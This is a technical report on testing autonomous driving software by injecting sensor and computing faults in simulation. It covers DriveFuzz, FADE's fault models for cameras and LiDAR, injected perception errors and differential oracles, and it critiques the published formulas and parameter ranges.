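# Fuzzing autonomous driving software with injected faults: guided search, differential testing and physical validation

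## Driving software, simulators and fuzzing

Fuzzing with injected faults is a way to test self-driving software. A test program runs the driving software in a simulator, makes a simulated sensor or computer malfunction in a particular way, records what the vehicle does, and uses the result to choose the next fault. The software under test, the autonomous driving system (ADS), turns sensor data into steering, braking and throttle commands. Such systems already carry passengers without a driver. China Daily reported that Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025.

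Road tests alone cannot show whether such a system is safe enough. If a fleet of a million vehicles, each driving an hour a day, is allowed one catastrophic failure in 1,000 days, the limit is one failure per billion hours. According to *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Concas, Nurminen and colleagues, 2020), a statistically sound check would take several billion hours of driving. Testing how the system handles faults would take even longer, because a sensor seldom breaks just when traffic is difficult. Developers therefore do much of their testing in simulation.

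### From sensor data to a braking command

Testers use the term "ego vehicle" for the car that the software drives. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a vehicle 50 metres ahead in the same lane is moving at 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. The ego vehicle then has five seconds to avoid a collision.

When the ego vehicle's camera takes a picture, a lens focuses light through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters onto an image sensor, and a signal processor turns the readings into a colour image. At about the same time, the car's LiDAR, a laser scanner, sweeps its surroundings with pulses and calculates the distance to each surface from the time a pulse takes to return. Each sweep produces a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions. The picture shows the slower vehicle's colour and outline but lacks depth. Its position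 and shape come from the point cloud, which carries little texture.

The perception software interprets both the camera picture and the point cloud. In systems such as Baidu's Apollo, separate neural networks process the two, and a further step merges their results into one estimate of the surroundings, as Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*. This merging, called multi-sensor fusion, improves accuracy and may let the software use a good sensor to compensate for a bad one.

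The estimate now contains a vehicle 50 metres ahead, travelling at 10 metres per second. A prediction module predicts where that vehicle will be over the next few seconds. The planning module, which already has a route to the destination, then computes a trajectory, a series of positions with a time for each. This trajectory slows the ego vehicle to keep it clear of the other vehicle's predicted positions. Finally, the control module converts the trajectory into commands for throttle, brake and steering. Apollo's documentation for version 3.0 divides the work in much this way. The modules run repeatedly and can run at different rates. On the test bench in *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026), the cameras deliver 10 pictures a second and the software issues 100 commands a second, so the brake receives about ten commands for each new picture.

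Each module works on the output of the one before, so an error in one can affect those that follow. *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes a small error in the measured distance to an object that nobody would notice in the perception module by itself but that makes the planner misbehave. Such errors are a good reason to test all the modules together.

Apollo is one of two large driving stacks with open source code, which is why so much published testing uses it. The other is Autoware, whose *Architecture 1.0* describes a similar chain of sensing, perception, planning and control, with a map and a localization module that tracks the vehicle's position. The field is moving towards end-to-end designs, in which one neural network maps sensor data straight to a trajectory or a steering command. However, Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* still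 gives the rule-based chain as the default in version 2.0.0, with a learned planner as an option. The move to end-to-end designs also worries the people who do the testing. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) had five practitioners at a car maker rate twelve open questions about testing, and the two rated highest both concerned end-to-end systems.

### Closed-loop simulation

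A driving test needs a scenario, which specifies the road, the environment, and the other road users and their movements. The slower vehicle ahead is among the simplest scenarios. An easy way to test the software on it would be to replay recorded camera and LiDAR data and inspect the output, but the recording doesn't change in response to the software's decisions. If the ego vehicle brakes a second late, the next recorded image still shows the gap that the original driver kept.

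In closed-loop simulation, the driving software's actions change what it senses next. The simulator applies the software's latest commands to the ego vehicle, moves the other road users, and computes what the sensors would register from the new positions. The software reads that data and issues its next commands. If it brakes late, the vehicle ahead looks larger in the next camera image and the next decision is harder. In Kim and colleagues' set-up, the cycle continues until the ego vehicle reaches its destination or a monitor detects a violation. They also make the software follow the simulator's clock, because a simulator that renders frames slower than real time would otherwise leave the software with too little sensor data.

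Kim and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source simulator that is probably the most common choice in research. It runs on the video game engine Unreal Engine and offers configurable cameras, LiDAR, radar and satellite positioning (*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Work on Apollo has often used LGSVL instead, and *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) highlights LGSVL's integration with Apollo and Autoware. LGSVL's developers have since announced that they were discontinuing it, in a notice that *Drivora* (2026) cites. Tian and colleagues ran Apollo in another platform, SORA-SVL. Autoware has its own simulator, AWSIM. Commercial simulators include NVIDIA DRIVE Sim and dSPACE's products. All these simulators only approximate real driving, and researchers call the difference the reality gap.

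Some test benches replace part of the simulation with real equipment. Yuan and Kurdahi run the driving software on a small computer like one a vehicle might carry, connected by cable to a workstation running CARLA. This hardware-in-the-loop testing exposes delays and computing errors that a simulation on a single large machine can miss.

### How a fuzzer works

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing. It means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. To test a program that opens image files, for example, a fuzzer might start from a valid image, called the seed. It mutates the seed, perhaps by flipping a few bits or cutting out a piece, and runs the program on the result. An oracle then checks whether the run went wrong. The oracle can just check for crashes, or it can be a sanitizer, a tool that also detects memory errors.

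A modern fuzzer uses feedback to improve on blind trial and error. It measures something about each run and keeps the promising inputs as parents for further mutation. Most feedback-driven fuzzers, including AFL, measure code coverage, which is how much of the program's code an input runs, according to *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022). They keep inputs that reach new code and discard those that don't.

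Kim and colleagues applied this loop to driving in a tool named DriveFuzz. The seed is a map with a start and a destination. The mutations add other vehicles, pedestrians and slippery patches, change how they behave, or alter the weather. The oracle checks for collisions, for infractions such as speeding or running a red light, and for a vehicle that stands still for more than 60 seconds without good reason. Each cycle adds one new road user or slippery patch to the scenario, tries several mutations, and passes the variant that produced the worst driving to the next cycle. DriveFuzz found 33 previously unknown bugs: 17 in Autoware, 13 in a simpler driving program that comes with CARLA, and three in CARLA itself.

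Code coverage, the usual feedback in fuzzing, did not carry over to driving software. A driving system is a set of loops that repeat many times a second, and nearly all of their code runs within a short stretch of ordinary driving. Coverage therefore levels off quickly, however the testing is progressing, and Kim and colleagues discarded it as a guide. In the example of the slower vehicle ahead, suppose the ego vehicle always brakes at 5 metres per second squared and uses up 10 metres of the gap before it matches the other vehicle's speed. If it starts braking with 20 metres left, the two come within 10 metres of each other; if it starts with 12 metres left, they come within 2 metres. Both runs execute the same braking code and neither ends in a collision, but a fuzzer looking for collisions should build on the second because it came closer to one.

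Doubts about coverage exist for ordinary software too. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) found no fundamental reason why more coverage should mean more bugs, and recommended it only as a secondary measure. Coverage still has some use in that role for driving software. *Dance of the ADS* (2024) reports higher code coverage for its own scenario fuzzer than for DriveFuzz, partly because some of DriveFuzz's scenarios ended the drive before the planning and control code had much to do. Coverage can therefore help identify tests that exercised very little of the software, but it indicates little about how close a test came to an accident.

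Researchers looked for substitutes in the physical world. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021) kept the idea of coverage but applied it to the ground: the fuzzer divides the driving area into squares one metre wide and discards any test in which the ego vehicle enters no new square. DriveFuzz measures the quality of the driving instead. Its score is

score = −(number of hard accelerations, hard brakings, hard turns, oversteers and understeers + *c*/*d*),

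where *d* is the smallest distance to any other road user during the run and *c* is a weight that the tester sets. Halving the smallest distance doubles the last term, so near misses weigh heavily, and the search favours low scores.

There is some direct evidence that measuring the distance between vehicles reveals danger that counting collisions misses. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulations of vehicles crossing an intersection without traffic lights, about half of them with errors in what the vehicle perceived. One kind of error, a linear drift, significantly reduced the smallest distance to other vehicles but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision. A fuzzer guided only by collision counts would have received little signal to explore this kind of error further.

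### Adding faults

DriveFuzz and similar tools change the world around the car, whereas in fault injection testers deliberately introduce a fault into the car's own systems while they are running and observe the effect. The practice is older than self-driving vehicles. Nascimento and colleagues recount that engineers injected faults at the pins of chips and exposed chips to radiation, and later used software to corrupt processors and memory. A fault can be a programming mistake, but it can also be a cracked lens, a loose mounting or a single flipped bit.

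Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) applied fault injection to a complete driving agent with *AVFI*, a tool they had first presented in 2018. They let a neural network drive in CARLA and corrupted its camera images, hardware, message timing or internal weights. Delays between the network's decisions and the car's response led to significantly more traffic violations per kilometre. Their next tool, Kayotee, could flip bits directly in the processors and track how the resulting errors spread or died out, according to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019). The same group's *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes DriveFI, which they tested on Apollo and on a system from NVIDIA. Over several weeks, 5,000 random injections produced no safety hazards. When a statistical model chose the faults, it picked out 561 in under four hours, and 460 of them led to hazards.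 Random faults mostly fade because the software recalculates everything many times a second and smooths its own output, and because most moments on the road leave some room for error. Finding the dangerous faults therefore requires a search, and fuzzing is one way to do it. Tian and colleagues (2025) combined fault injection and fuzzing in FADE, which injects camera and LiDAR faults into Apollo and adjusts them with a genetic algorithm. FADE also uses differential testing, which means running two variants of a system on the same input and comparing their behaviour, in this case the car with the fault and the car without it. Tian and colleagues point out that earlier work on camera faults had skipped that comparison and so could not tell whether a given violation would have happened anyway.

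A rough road might knock the LiDAR on the car 50 metres behind the slower vehicle, tilting the sensor back by one degree, a fault that Tian and colleagues include in FADE under the name deflection. The software still converts laser returns into positions as though the sensor were level, so everything ahead appears lower than it is. At 50 metres the error is 50 × tan 1°, or 0.87 metres. More than half of the back of an ordinary car then appears below the assumed road level, and a perception module that discards ground points may discard those points too.

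The camera still has a clear view, so sensor fusion may detect the slower vehicle. If it does not, the vehicle reappears in the point cloud as the gap closes, because the error shrinks too, falling to 0.35 metres at 20 metres. A car that recognises the danger at 20 metres and brakes at 5 metres per second squared has 10 metres to spare, but one that starts braking at 9 metres hits the vehicle in front. The outcome depends on the angle and direction of the lean, the speeds, and how much weight the software gives each sensor.

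## Sensor and computing faults as sets of parameters

ISO 26262, the international standard on the functional safety of road vehicles, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component or a whole system to fail, such as a loose mounting that lets the LiDAR lean back by one degree. An error is a difference between a measured or computed value and the correct one, such as when the tilt makes a vehicle appear 0.87 metres too low. A failure occurs when a fault makes something stop behaving as intended, for example when the car no longer brakes for the vehicle ahead. This report takes these definitions from *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of faults in outward-facing sensors. Many faults never become failures of the car. If the camera still detects the vehicle and the fusion software relies on the camera, the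 car brakes as usual despite the error in the point cloud.

A working sensor can also give the software bad data. For example, a camera pointed at a low sun produces a washed-out picture. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from such performance limitations and leaves out the faults that ISO 26262 covers. Perception researchers often ignore this distinction. Possenti and colleagues also use "fault" for anything that corrupts a sensor's output, and FADE's list of faults is just as broad.

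An adversarial attack differs from a fault because somebody chooses the disturbance to do harm. Tian and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers fed false signals to a LiDAR, and others in which they shaped an object so that the driving software failed to detect it and crashed into it. In a difficult scenario, the sensors deliver good data but the traffic is hard to handle, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

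### Rain, glare and black cars

Rain is awkward to place within these boundaries. Rain in the air weakens light a little with every metre. To simulate this for LiDAR, Possenti and colleagues multiply the strength of each return by exp(−2σ*r*), where *r* is the distance to the object, σ is the density of the weather, and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. They calculate σ from the visibility *V*, using σ = 3.912/*V*. In weather that cuts visibility to 100 metres, an object 20 metres away returns 21% of its normal signal and an object 50 metres away returns 2%. A drop on the lens, in contrast, covers the same patch of the picture however far away the objects behind it are, and it can stay after the rain stops.

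Under the standards, both kinds of rain are performance limitations, since the camera and the LiDAR are intact. The difference matters more to a tester, who has to decide what the fault-free run should contain. FADE varies the weather as part of the scenario and injects drops on the lens as a fault, so the fault-free run of a rainy scenario has rain in the air and a dry lens. Tian and colleagues describe no rule that ties the drops to the weather, so FADE could presumably also inject them under a clear sky.

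Headlight glare can fall into three of the classes. It is usually a performance limitation, because the picture recovers once the oncoming car has passed. Very intense light can permanently destroy pixels, which Possenti and colleagues list as a hardware fault, with another car's LiDAR laser as a possible source. Glare is an attack if somebody aims a lamp at the camera on purpose. A formula that turns part of the picture white could model all three, but the cause affects how long the fault should last, which other faults should accompany it, and how likely it is.

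The same review counts dark materials that reflect too little laser light, including black cars, among its environmental faults. A fault-free run could then contain no black cars, which is an odd standard for a driving system. It makes more sense to treat the black car as part of the scenario and reserve fault injection for conditions of the sensor itself and the surfaces in front of it.

### FADE's 24 fault models

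A fault model is a formula or routine that corrupts data the way a given fault would, with parameters that a tester can adjust. A fault instance is a fault model with every parameter set to a value. For example, "LiDAR tilt" is a model with two angles as parameters, and "one degree back, zero degrees sideways" is an instance of it.

Tian and colleagues decided which models to build using failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how each part of a device can fail and what would follow. Secci and Ceccarelli had already done this for colour cameras in 2020. According to Possenti and colleagues, the 2020 analysis covers damage such as cracked lenses, dead pixels and missing colour filters, as well as processing failures such as incomplete noise reduction. Secci and Ceccarelli also injected camera failures into a driving system, but it relied on cameras alone and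 had no LiDAR to compensate for the damaged images. FADE built on Secci and Ceccarelli's list and added LiDAR failures.

FADE has 16 fault models for cameras and 8 for LiDAR. Tian and colleagues call a fault active if it comes from damage or malfunction in the sensor and passive if something in the surroundings interferes with a working sensor.

| Sensor | Kind | Affected part | Fault models |
|---|---|---|---|
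| Camera | Active | Body | Deflection (a change of angle), displacement (a change of position), internal dirt |
| Camera | Active | Lens | Broken lens, brightness change |
| Camera | Active | Image sensor and signal processor | Blur, internal scatter (colour noise) |
| Camera | Passive | Lens | Occlusion, external scatter (mud spots), dust, raindrops, snow grains, mist, ice |
| Camera | Passive | Image sensor | Overexposure |
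| Camera | Passive | Colour filter | White balance shift |
| LiDAR | Active | Enclosure | Deflection, displacement |
| LiDAR | Active | Emitter | Beam loss |
| LiDAR | Active | Processing unit | Line fault (noise from internal circuits) |
| LiDAR | Passive | Receiver | Electromagnetic interference, crosstalk from other cars' LiDARs |
| LiDAR | Passive | Scanner | Rain and snow pollution |
| LiDAR | Passive | Processing unit | Strong light interference |

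These 24 faults form 276 possible pairs. Tian and colleagues reason that independent faults seldom coincide, so they combine faults only if the same condition causes them all. They tested three such conditions: a bumpy road, which can both rotate and shift a sensor; sleet, which puts rain and snow on a sensor; and a high beam, which overexposes the camera and floods the LiDAR's detectors.

The rule keeps the number of tests manageable, but it treats faults as brief. Two independent faults rarely begin in the same minute, but a cracked lens stays cracked until someone replaces it, and the car will eventually drive through rain with it. Possenti and colleagues call such pairs synergistic faults. Their examples include a cracked lens with condensation and a faulty LiDAR scanner in fog, both of which FADE's rule excludes. They derived the pairs by combining single faults on paper, so the pairs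 are plausible but haven't been shown to be common or especially dangerous.

### The raindrop formula

The FADE paper prints formulas for three of the 24 models and refers readers to the project's code repository for the rest. The camera formula it prints is for raindrops. For each pixel, the corrupted brightness *I*ᵣ is

*I*ᵣ = (1 − *L*) · *I*ₑ + *L* · (*t* · *I*ₑ + (1 − *t*) · *N*)

Here *I*ₑ is the brightness that a clean lens would give. The mask *L* is 1 if a streak of water covers the pixel and 0 if not. An uncovered pixel keeps its original brightness, while a covered one becomes a blend of that brightness and random noise *N*. The transparency *t* is the original brightness's share of the blend, from 0 for a streak that hides everything to 1 for one that changes nothing. For example, if a covered pixel has an original brightness of 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the transparency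 is 0.7 and the noise is 20, its new brightness is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 20, or 146.

The noise comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so on average a streak darkens whatever is behind it. Real drops also bend light and can make bright sky appear in a dark part of the picture. Tian and colleagues use the noise to represent this distortion, but random speckle is a crude substitute for a small, displaced image of the sky.

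The mask adds up the contributions of *n* streaks:

*L* = Σ H( [(*y* − *y*ᵢ) − tan θᵢ · (*x* − *x*ᵢ)] / *l*² )

Streak *i* starts at (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), runs at angle θᵢ and has length *l*. The expression in square brackets is zero for pixels on the line through the starting point at that angle, positive on one side and negative on the other. Tian and colleagues describe the step function H as returning 1 within the length of the streak and 0 elsewhere.

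The printed formula does not quite do that. An ordinary step function returns 1 for every positive number, so each streak would cover half the picture, and dividing by *l*² would have no effect because it never changes the sign. The sum would also be 2 where two streaks cross, which breaks the blending formula. The code presumably draws short segments and limits the mask to 1, but anyone rebuilding the model from the paper would have to work that out.

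The model has eight settings: the number of streaks, the spread of the noise, and a minimum and maximum each for transparency, length and angle. One instance might have 30 streaks, each 20 to 60 pixels long and leaning by 5 to 15 degrees, with a transparency between 0.6 and 0.8 and a noise spread of 25. The program draws the values for each streak at random within those limits, so two injections of the same instance can cover different parts of the picture. One might hide the vehicle ahead while the other hides a tree. Possenti and colleagues record the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, so that a tester can recreate each corrupted frame exactly. Their program also keeps a crack in the same place from frame to frame and redraws only the faults that change quickly.

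### The tilted LiDAR

The tilt model takes each point in the LiDAR's point cloud and rotates it around the sensor. Let *x* point forward, *y* to the left and *z* upward. The angle η tilts the sensor forward or back, and ξ tilts it to one side. A rotation matrix then gives the weights for computing each new coordinate from the three old ones:

| | Old *x* | Old *y* | Old *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| New *x* | cos η | sin ξ sin η | cos ξ sin η |
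| New *y* | 0 | cos ξ | −sin ξ |
| New *z* | −sin η | sin ξ cos η | cos ξ cos η |

A point 40 metres straight ahead at the height of the sensor has coordinates (40, 0, 0). If the tilt is η = 1° and ξ = 0, only the first column matters, because the old *y* and *z* are zero. The new *x* is 40 × cos 1°, or 39.99 metres, so the distance hardly changes, and the new *y* is still zero. The new *z* is −40 × sin 1°, or −0.70 metres, so one degree of tilt lowers the point by 70 centimetres.

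The error depends on direction. For a point 40 metres away but 60 degrees off to the side, it is half as large, at 35 centimetres. For a point directly to the left it is zero, because the sensor tilted around that axis. Tian and colleagues describe the same pattern, with the largest vertical error in the direction of the tilt and almost none at right angles to it.

The printed matrix does not match that description because it swaps two of the entries above, putting cos ξ sin η in the top row and sin ξ cos η in the bottom row. With this matrix, a one-degree backward tilt would raise a car that is 40 metres to the left by 70 centimetres, when the car should stay where it is. Both versions give the same result for points straight ahead at sensor height. The error is harmless if it appears only in the paper, but if the code contains it too, FADE's tilted LiDAR also distorts the scene at the sides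 in a way that no real tilt would, which could matter at intersections.

Neither angle describes a sensor twisting around its vertical axis. A one-degree twist would make the vehicle 40 metres ahead appear 70 centimetres to the side of its true position, about a fifth of a typical lane's width, and could make it seem to be drifting out of its lane. Possenti and colleagues define misalignment more generally, with three angles and three shifts in position.

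FADE has a separate model for a LiDAR that shifts without turning. Tian and colleagues adapted it from a structural engineering method that uses laser scans to measure how far beams and bridges have bent. The method divides the scene into a grid, averages the heights of the points in each cell and adds terms for strain. A simpler model would add the same offset to every point, since a sensor pushed back by 5 centimetres misplaces everything by 5 centimetres at any distance. A shifted sensor does not strain the road in front of it, so it is hard to see what the extra steps contribute.

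### Five categories by origin

Possenti and colleagues published their classification along with a free toolkit of 94 injection routines, 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar. FADE has no radar faults at all. Their five categories go by the origin of the fault:

- Hardware faults, such as a worn laser or a dead pixel (26 routines).
- Environmental faults, such as fog or mud on the sensor window (34).
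- Calibration faults, in which the sensor works but the software has the wrong figures for its position, angle or colour balance (9).
- Software faults inside the sensor, such as lost data or wrong time stamps (16).
- Synergistic faults, which combine different origins (9).

The software category covers the largest omission from FADE's list. One routine delivers each camera or LiDAR frame 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames late, depending on the severity. At ten frames a second, the longest delay is 0.8 seconds. With that delay, a car closing on a slower vehicle at 10 metres per second would overestimate the distance between them by 8 metres, even though the image would have no visible defect. None of the cracks, dirt and misalignment in FADE's list would produce this error.

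The two schemes classify some faults differently. A white balance shift is passive in FADE, which gives the example of a camera at sunset, but Possenti and colleagues treat it as a calibration fault, citing FADE as their source. A tilted LiDAR is active in FADE. In the newer scheme, it is a calibration fault if the tilt is constant and an environmental fault if the mounting rocks as the car drives. The formulas are the same in either scheme, but the finer categories are more useful after a test has found a problem, because they suggest different remedies. Time stamps can reveal a delayed frame, but to detect a misaligned sensor, the software has to compare its data with another sensor's.

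The toolkit and FADE also have different purposes. Possenti and colleagues demonstrated their routines on recorded frames from Boreas, a public driving dataset, and their paper shows what the corrupted data look like. Using the routines to test driving would require connecting them to a closed-loop simulator.

### Where a fault enters the software

FADE corrupts the sensor data and lets Apollo's perception software deal with the result. Nascimento and colleagues start one step later. They leave the sensors alone and change the list of surrounding vehicles that perception hands to the control software. They call these false perceptions hallucinations, and they built six types:

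- Linear drift multiplies each crossing vehicle's distance to the intersection by 1 + *u*, where *u* is a random number between −1 and 1 that stays fixed for the run.
- Angular drift rotates the positions of vehicles by 5, 10, 20 or 25 degrees.
- Phantom perception adds a vehicle that does not exist.
- Missed detection removes one that does.
- A blind region hides everything in a sector 40, 50 or 60 degrees wide.
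- Latency delays the list by about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds.

Each hallucination also has a probability, from 1% to 50%, and a persistence, either permanent or intermittent. A permanent one either appears at the start of a run and stays, or does not appear in that run. An intermittent one is redrawn at random in every cycle of the software, about 69 times a second, so even at 1% it appears about once every 1.5 seconds. There were 200 combinations, each run about 50 times.

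The odds of a collision at the simulated intersection were 3.1 times as high with a hallucination switched on as without one. Missed detections raised the odds most, by a factor of 5.2, followed by blind regions (4.9), angular drift (2.5), phantoms (2.2) and latency (1.8). The average smallest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.6 to 7.0 metres.

Injecting faults at this point takes little computing power, and Nascimento and colleagues ran their simulations on an ordinary laptop. The same routines can work with any sensors and any perception software. However, the method doesn't show whether a real fault would produce the hallucination. When FADE tilts a LiDAR, Apollo may lose the vehicle ahead or still detect it with the camera. An injected missed detection deletes the vehicle outright, so sensor fusion can't compensate. Nascimento and colleagues also used a simplified controller and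 a single type of intersection, so their factors describe that set-up and provide little information about Apollo.

A stray particle or a voltage dip can also corrupt the computation itself by flipping a bit in memory or the processor from 0 to 1 or the reverse. Computers often store a distance such as 50 metres as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. Flipping the last of those 23 bits changes the distance by about four thousandths of a millimetre. Flipping one bit of the exponent turns 50 metres into 100, and flipping another turns it into 3.125, which might make the car brake hard unnecessarily.

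The parameters of this fault are which number to corrupt, which bit of it, and when. They are much harder to search than an angle because neighbouring bits can have completely different effects. A tilt of 1.1 degrees usually has about the same effect as a tilt of 1.0, so a search over angles can approach a dangerous value in small steps. FADE does not inject faults at this level, but Jha and colleagues' tools, described above, do, and Yuan and Kurdahi's test bench does so on real hardware.

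### Who decides how bad a fault can be

A weakness of all these models is that someone has to set limits for each parameter, and those limits help determine what the tests find. If the LiDAR can tilt by at most 0.2 degrees, the largest error at 40 metres is 14 centimetres, and the car will probably cope. If the limit is 10 degrees, the error reaches nearly 7 metres, which makes the vehicle ahead appear well below the road. A tester could therefore correctly report either that the software tolerates tilted sensors or that it fails with them, depending on the limit.

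A guided search favours fault instances that bring the car closer to an accident, so it tends to move towards the harsh end of whatever range it has. Possenti and colleagues did something similar by hand when they prepared their illustrations. They report that for three LiDAR faults they tried 100 random patterns and picked the one that hid the most distant points. A guided fuzzer makes this kind of selection in every test. It may find an arrangement of raindrops that covers the one vehicle that matters, which is closer to what an attacker would choose than to what weather usually produces. The search is therefore useful for finding out whether a dangerous arrangement exists, but not for estimating how often rain is dangerous.

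Tian and colleagues list parameter ranges among the threats to the validity of their results. They respond that the search can adapt to any range, and that FADE "guarantees thorough exploration" whatever the range's size. The search can adapt in the limited sense that a genetic algorithm will run on any range it is given, but this doesn't make the range the right one. The paper also gives no numerical limits for any of the 24 models, so a reader can't tell whether the largest tilt was half a degree or twenty degrees.

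The guarantee doesn't hold either. FADE starts with four random instances of a fault and stops when its best four have stayed the same for three generations. Doubling the ranges of all eight settings in the raindrop model would make the search space 256 times larger, but the search would still begin with four instances. It could easily settle on a moderately bad region and miss a narrow one that is worse. Tian and colleagues say they plan to study the effect of different ranges, which would be a better answer than the guarantee.

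Tian and colleagues' results indicate how much the choice of fault model matters. They took corruption routines from an existing benchmark and ran them with FADE's search in the same scenarios. For misaligned sensors, the benchmark's version led to 52.5 violations on average and FADE's to 95.9. They take this as evidence that FADE's fault injection is more effective. It may be, but harsher faults would produce the same difference, and we can't separate the two explanations without the ranges.

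The hallucination study does publish its settings, and the errors they produce are severe. Its linear drift can make a vehicle 60 metres from the intersection appear anywhere from 0 to 120 metres away. Its smallest angular drift is 5 degrees, and its largest shifts the apparent position of a vehicle 40 metres away by about 17 metres. With milder errors, the six types might rank differently.

Testers can depend less on the upper limit by reporting a threshold, the smallest tilt at which the car fails in a given scenario. A workshop could compare that threshold with how accurately it can align a sensor. Thresholds work best for faults that get steadily worse as one parameter grows, which is probably true of tilt but not of raindrops, whose effect depends heavily on where they land.

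### How common and how severe real faults are

Few measurements from real cars exist, though they would settle many of these questions. The four severity levels in Possenti and colleagues' toolkit, from mild to extreme, are mostly estimates. Some follow a physical law, such as the one for light in fog, but none has been checked against real degraded sensors. Possenti and colleagues leave that check to future work and advise users to treat the results as evidence of sensitivity rather than as safety figures.

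The best data available is on weather. Several public datasets contain drives through rain, snow or fog, and the rain and snow sequences in Boreas could be used to calibrate the models. For other faults, studies of single mechanisms, such as how temperature shifts a LiDAR's calibration or how dust and moisture affect radar signals, can help set realistic limits for one parameter at a time. Few public recordings have labelled hardware, calibration or software faults, and radar hardware faults are the least documented.

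Figures for frequency are even harder to find. Neither the FADE paper nor the review by Possenti and colleagues gives a rate for any fault, per car or per hour of driving. In the hallucination study, Nascimento and colleagues chose experimental probabilities of 1% to 50% to cover everything from rare to frequent faults. They used crash reports that the US road safety regulator collected from 2021 to 2025 only to show that intersections are a relevant place to test. Those reports are not adjusted for distance driven, so they don't give a rate.

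A count of violations is a poor measure of risk unless it is weighted by how often each fault occurs. Suppose a tilted LiDAR causes violations in 90 of 100 test scenarios but affects one car in 100,000, while drops on the lens cause violations in 10 of 100 and affect one car in 20 on a given day. The drops would then cause more than 500 times as many violations on the road, even though the tilt causes nine times as many in the simulator.

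## Comparing runs with and without the fault

Counting violations also assumes that the fault caused them. Suppose a car with a tilted LiDAR breaks a safety rule in 90 of 100 test scenarios. If the same car with a level LiDAR breaks a rule in 60 of the same 100 scenarios, the tilt may have made the difference in as few as 30. The bugs that DriveFuzz found show that driving software does fail without an injected fault.

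Watching a crash may not show whether the injected fault caused it. For example, a pedestrian might step out 8 metres in front of a car travelling at 15 metres per second with mud on its camera lens. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian even with a clean lens. A tester who saw only this run could easily blame the mud.

FADE therefore attributes a violation to the fault only if the fault-free run of the same scenario was safe.

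### FADE's oracle

During each run, FADE records the position, speed and orientation of the ego vehicle and of every other road user. Tian and colleagues then check the recordings against four rules, which the ego vehicle breaks in the following cases:

- Collision (Co): it hits any object.
- Obstruction (TS): it blocks or interrupts another road user, compared with how that road user moved in the fault-free run.
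- Traffic violation (TV): it exceeds the speed limit or runs a red light.
- Destination (TD): by the end of the scenario, it has not reached the destination that it reached in the fault-free run.

A violation counts as caused by the fault if two conditions hold together:

Faulty run: F(Co ∨ TS ∨ TV ∨ TD)

Fault-free run: G(¬Co ∧ ¬TS ∧ ¬TV ∧ ¬TD)

F means "at some moment in the run" and G means "at every moment". The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ stand for "or", "and" and "not". The formula holds when the faulty run breaks at least one rule at some point and the fault-free run never breaks any. The printed version has a small error. It applies the destination rule to the fault-free run at every moment, so the car would have to be at its destination from the start. The rule only makes sense at the end of the run, where the formula for the faulty run applies it.

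A tester can check for collisions and traffic violations in a single recording, but needs to compare it with the fault-free run to detect obstruction or failure to arrive. If a van waits behind the ego vehicle for ten seconds, the tester can't tell from that recording alone whether the wait was normal. If the van drove straight through in the fault-free run, the ego vehicle probably held it up. Tian and colleagues don't say how long a delay has to be before it counts, so it is unclear whether a half-second delay would be a violation.

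This comparison can't reveal whether the fault-free car obstructs traffic, because there is no third run to compare the fault-free run with. A car that always hesitates at roundabouts and holds up the traffic behind it would pass as safe, and so would a fault that left the hesitation unchanged.

The destination rule also penalises caution. If the software noticed that its LiDAR was misaligned and pulled over, many engineers would call that the right response to a broken sensor, but FADE would count it as a violation, in the same total as a collision. Reporting violations of each of the four rules separately would show how many were dangerous.

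FADE uses a guided search to try many instances of a fault in each scenario. Tian and colleagues count the fault as able to cause violations in that scenario only if more than five of its instances do so.

### The causal argument

The reasoning behind the oracle has four premises:

1. Both runs use the same scenario.
2. Apart from the fault and its effects, nothing differs between the runs.
3. The fault-free run breaks no rule.
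4. The faulty run breaks a rule.

It follows that the fault caused the violation, in the sense that the violation would not have happened without it.

Zhong, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, use a stricter version of this idea, taken from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. A condition is an actual cause of an event if both occurred, if changing the condition while holding fixed everything it does not influence prevents the event, and if the condition contains nothing superfluous. Without the last requirement, "being tall and studying hard" would count as a cause of good grades.

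The clause about influence matters when other road users react to the ego vehicle. If a tilted LiDAR makes the car brake for an obstacle that isn't there, the driver behind may swerve into the next lane and hit a cyclist. The traffic differs between the two runs, but only because of the fault, so the argument still holds. It would fail if the simulator drew the other drivers' decisions at random in each run, since the driver behind might have swerved even without the fault.

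Reactions and timing can also produce causes that are real but uninformative. Suppose the needless braking delays the car by three seconds and has no other effect. Half a kilometre later, a lorry runs a red light and hits the car. Without the fault, the car would have cleared the junction three seconds earlier, so the fault did cause the collision. But a slow pedestrian could have caused the same delay, and on another day the delay could have prevented a collision, so a developer learns nothing about sensor faults from this case. One way to detect such a case is to delay the car by three seconds in the fault-free run and check whether the lorry still hits it.

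### What else can differ between two runs

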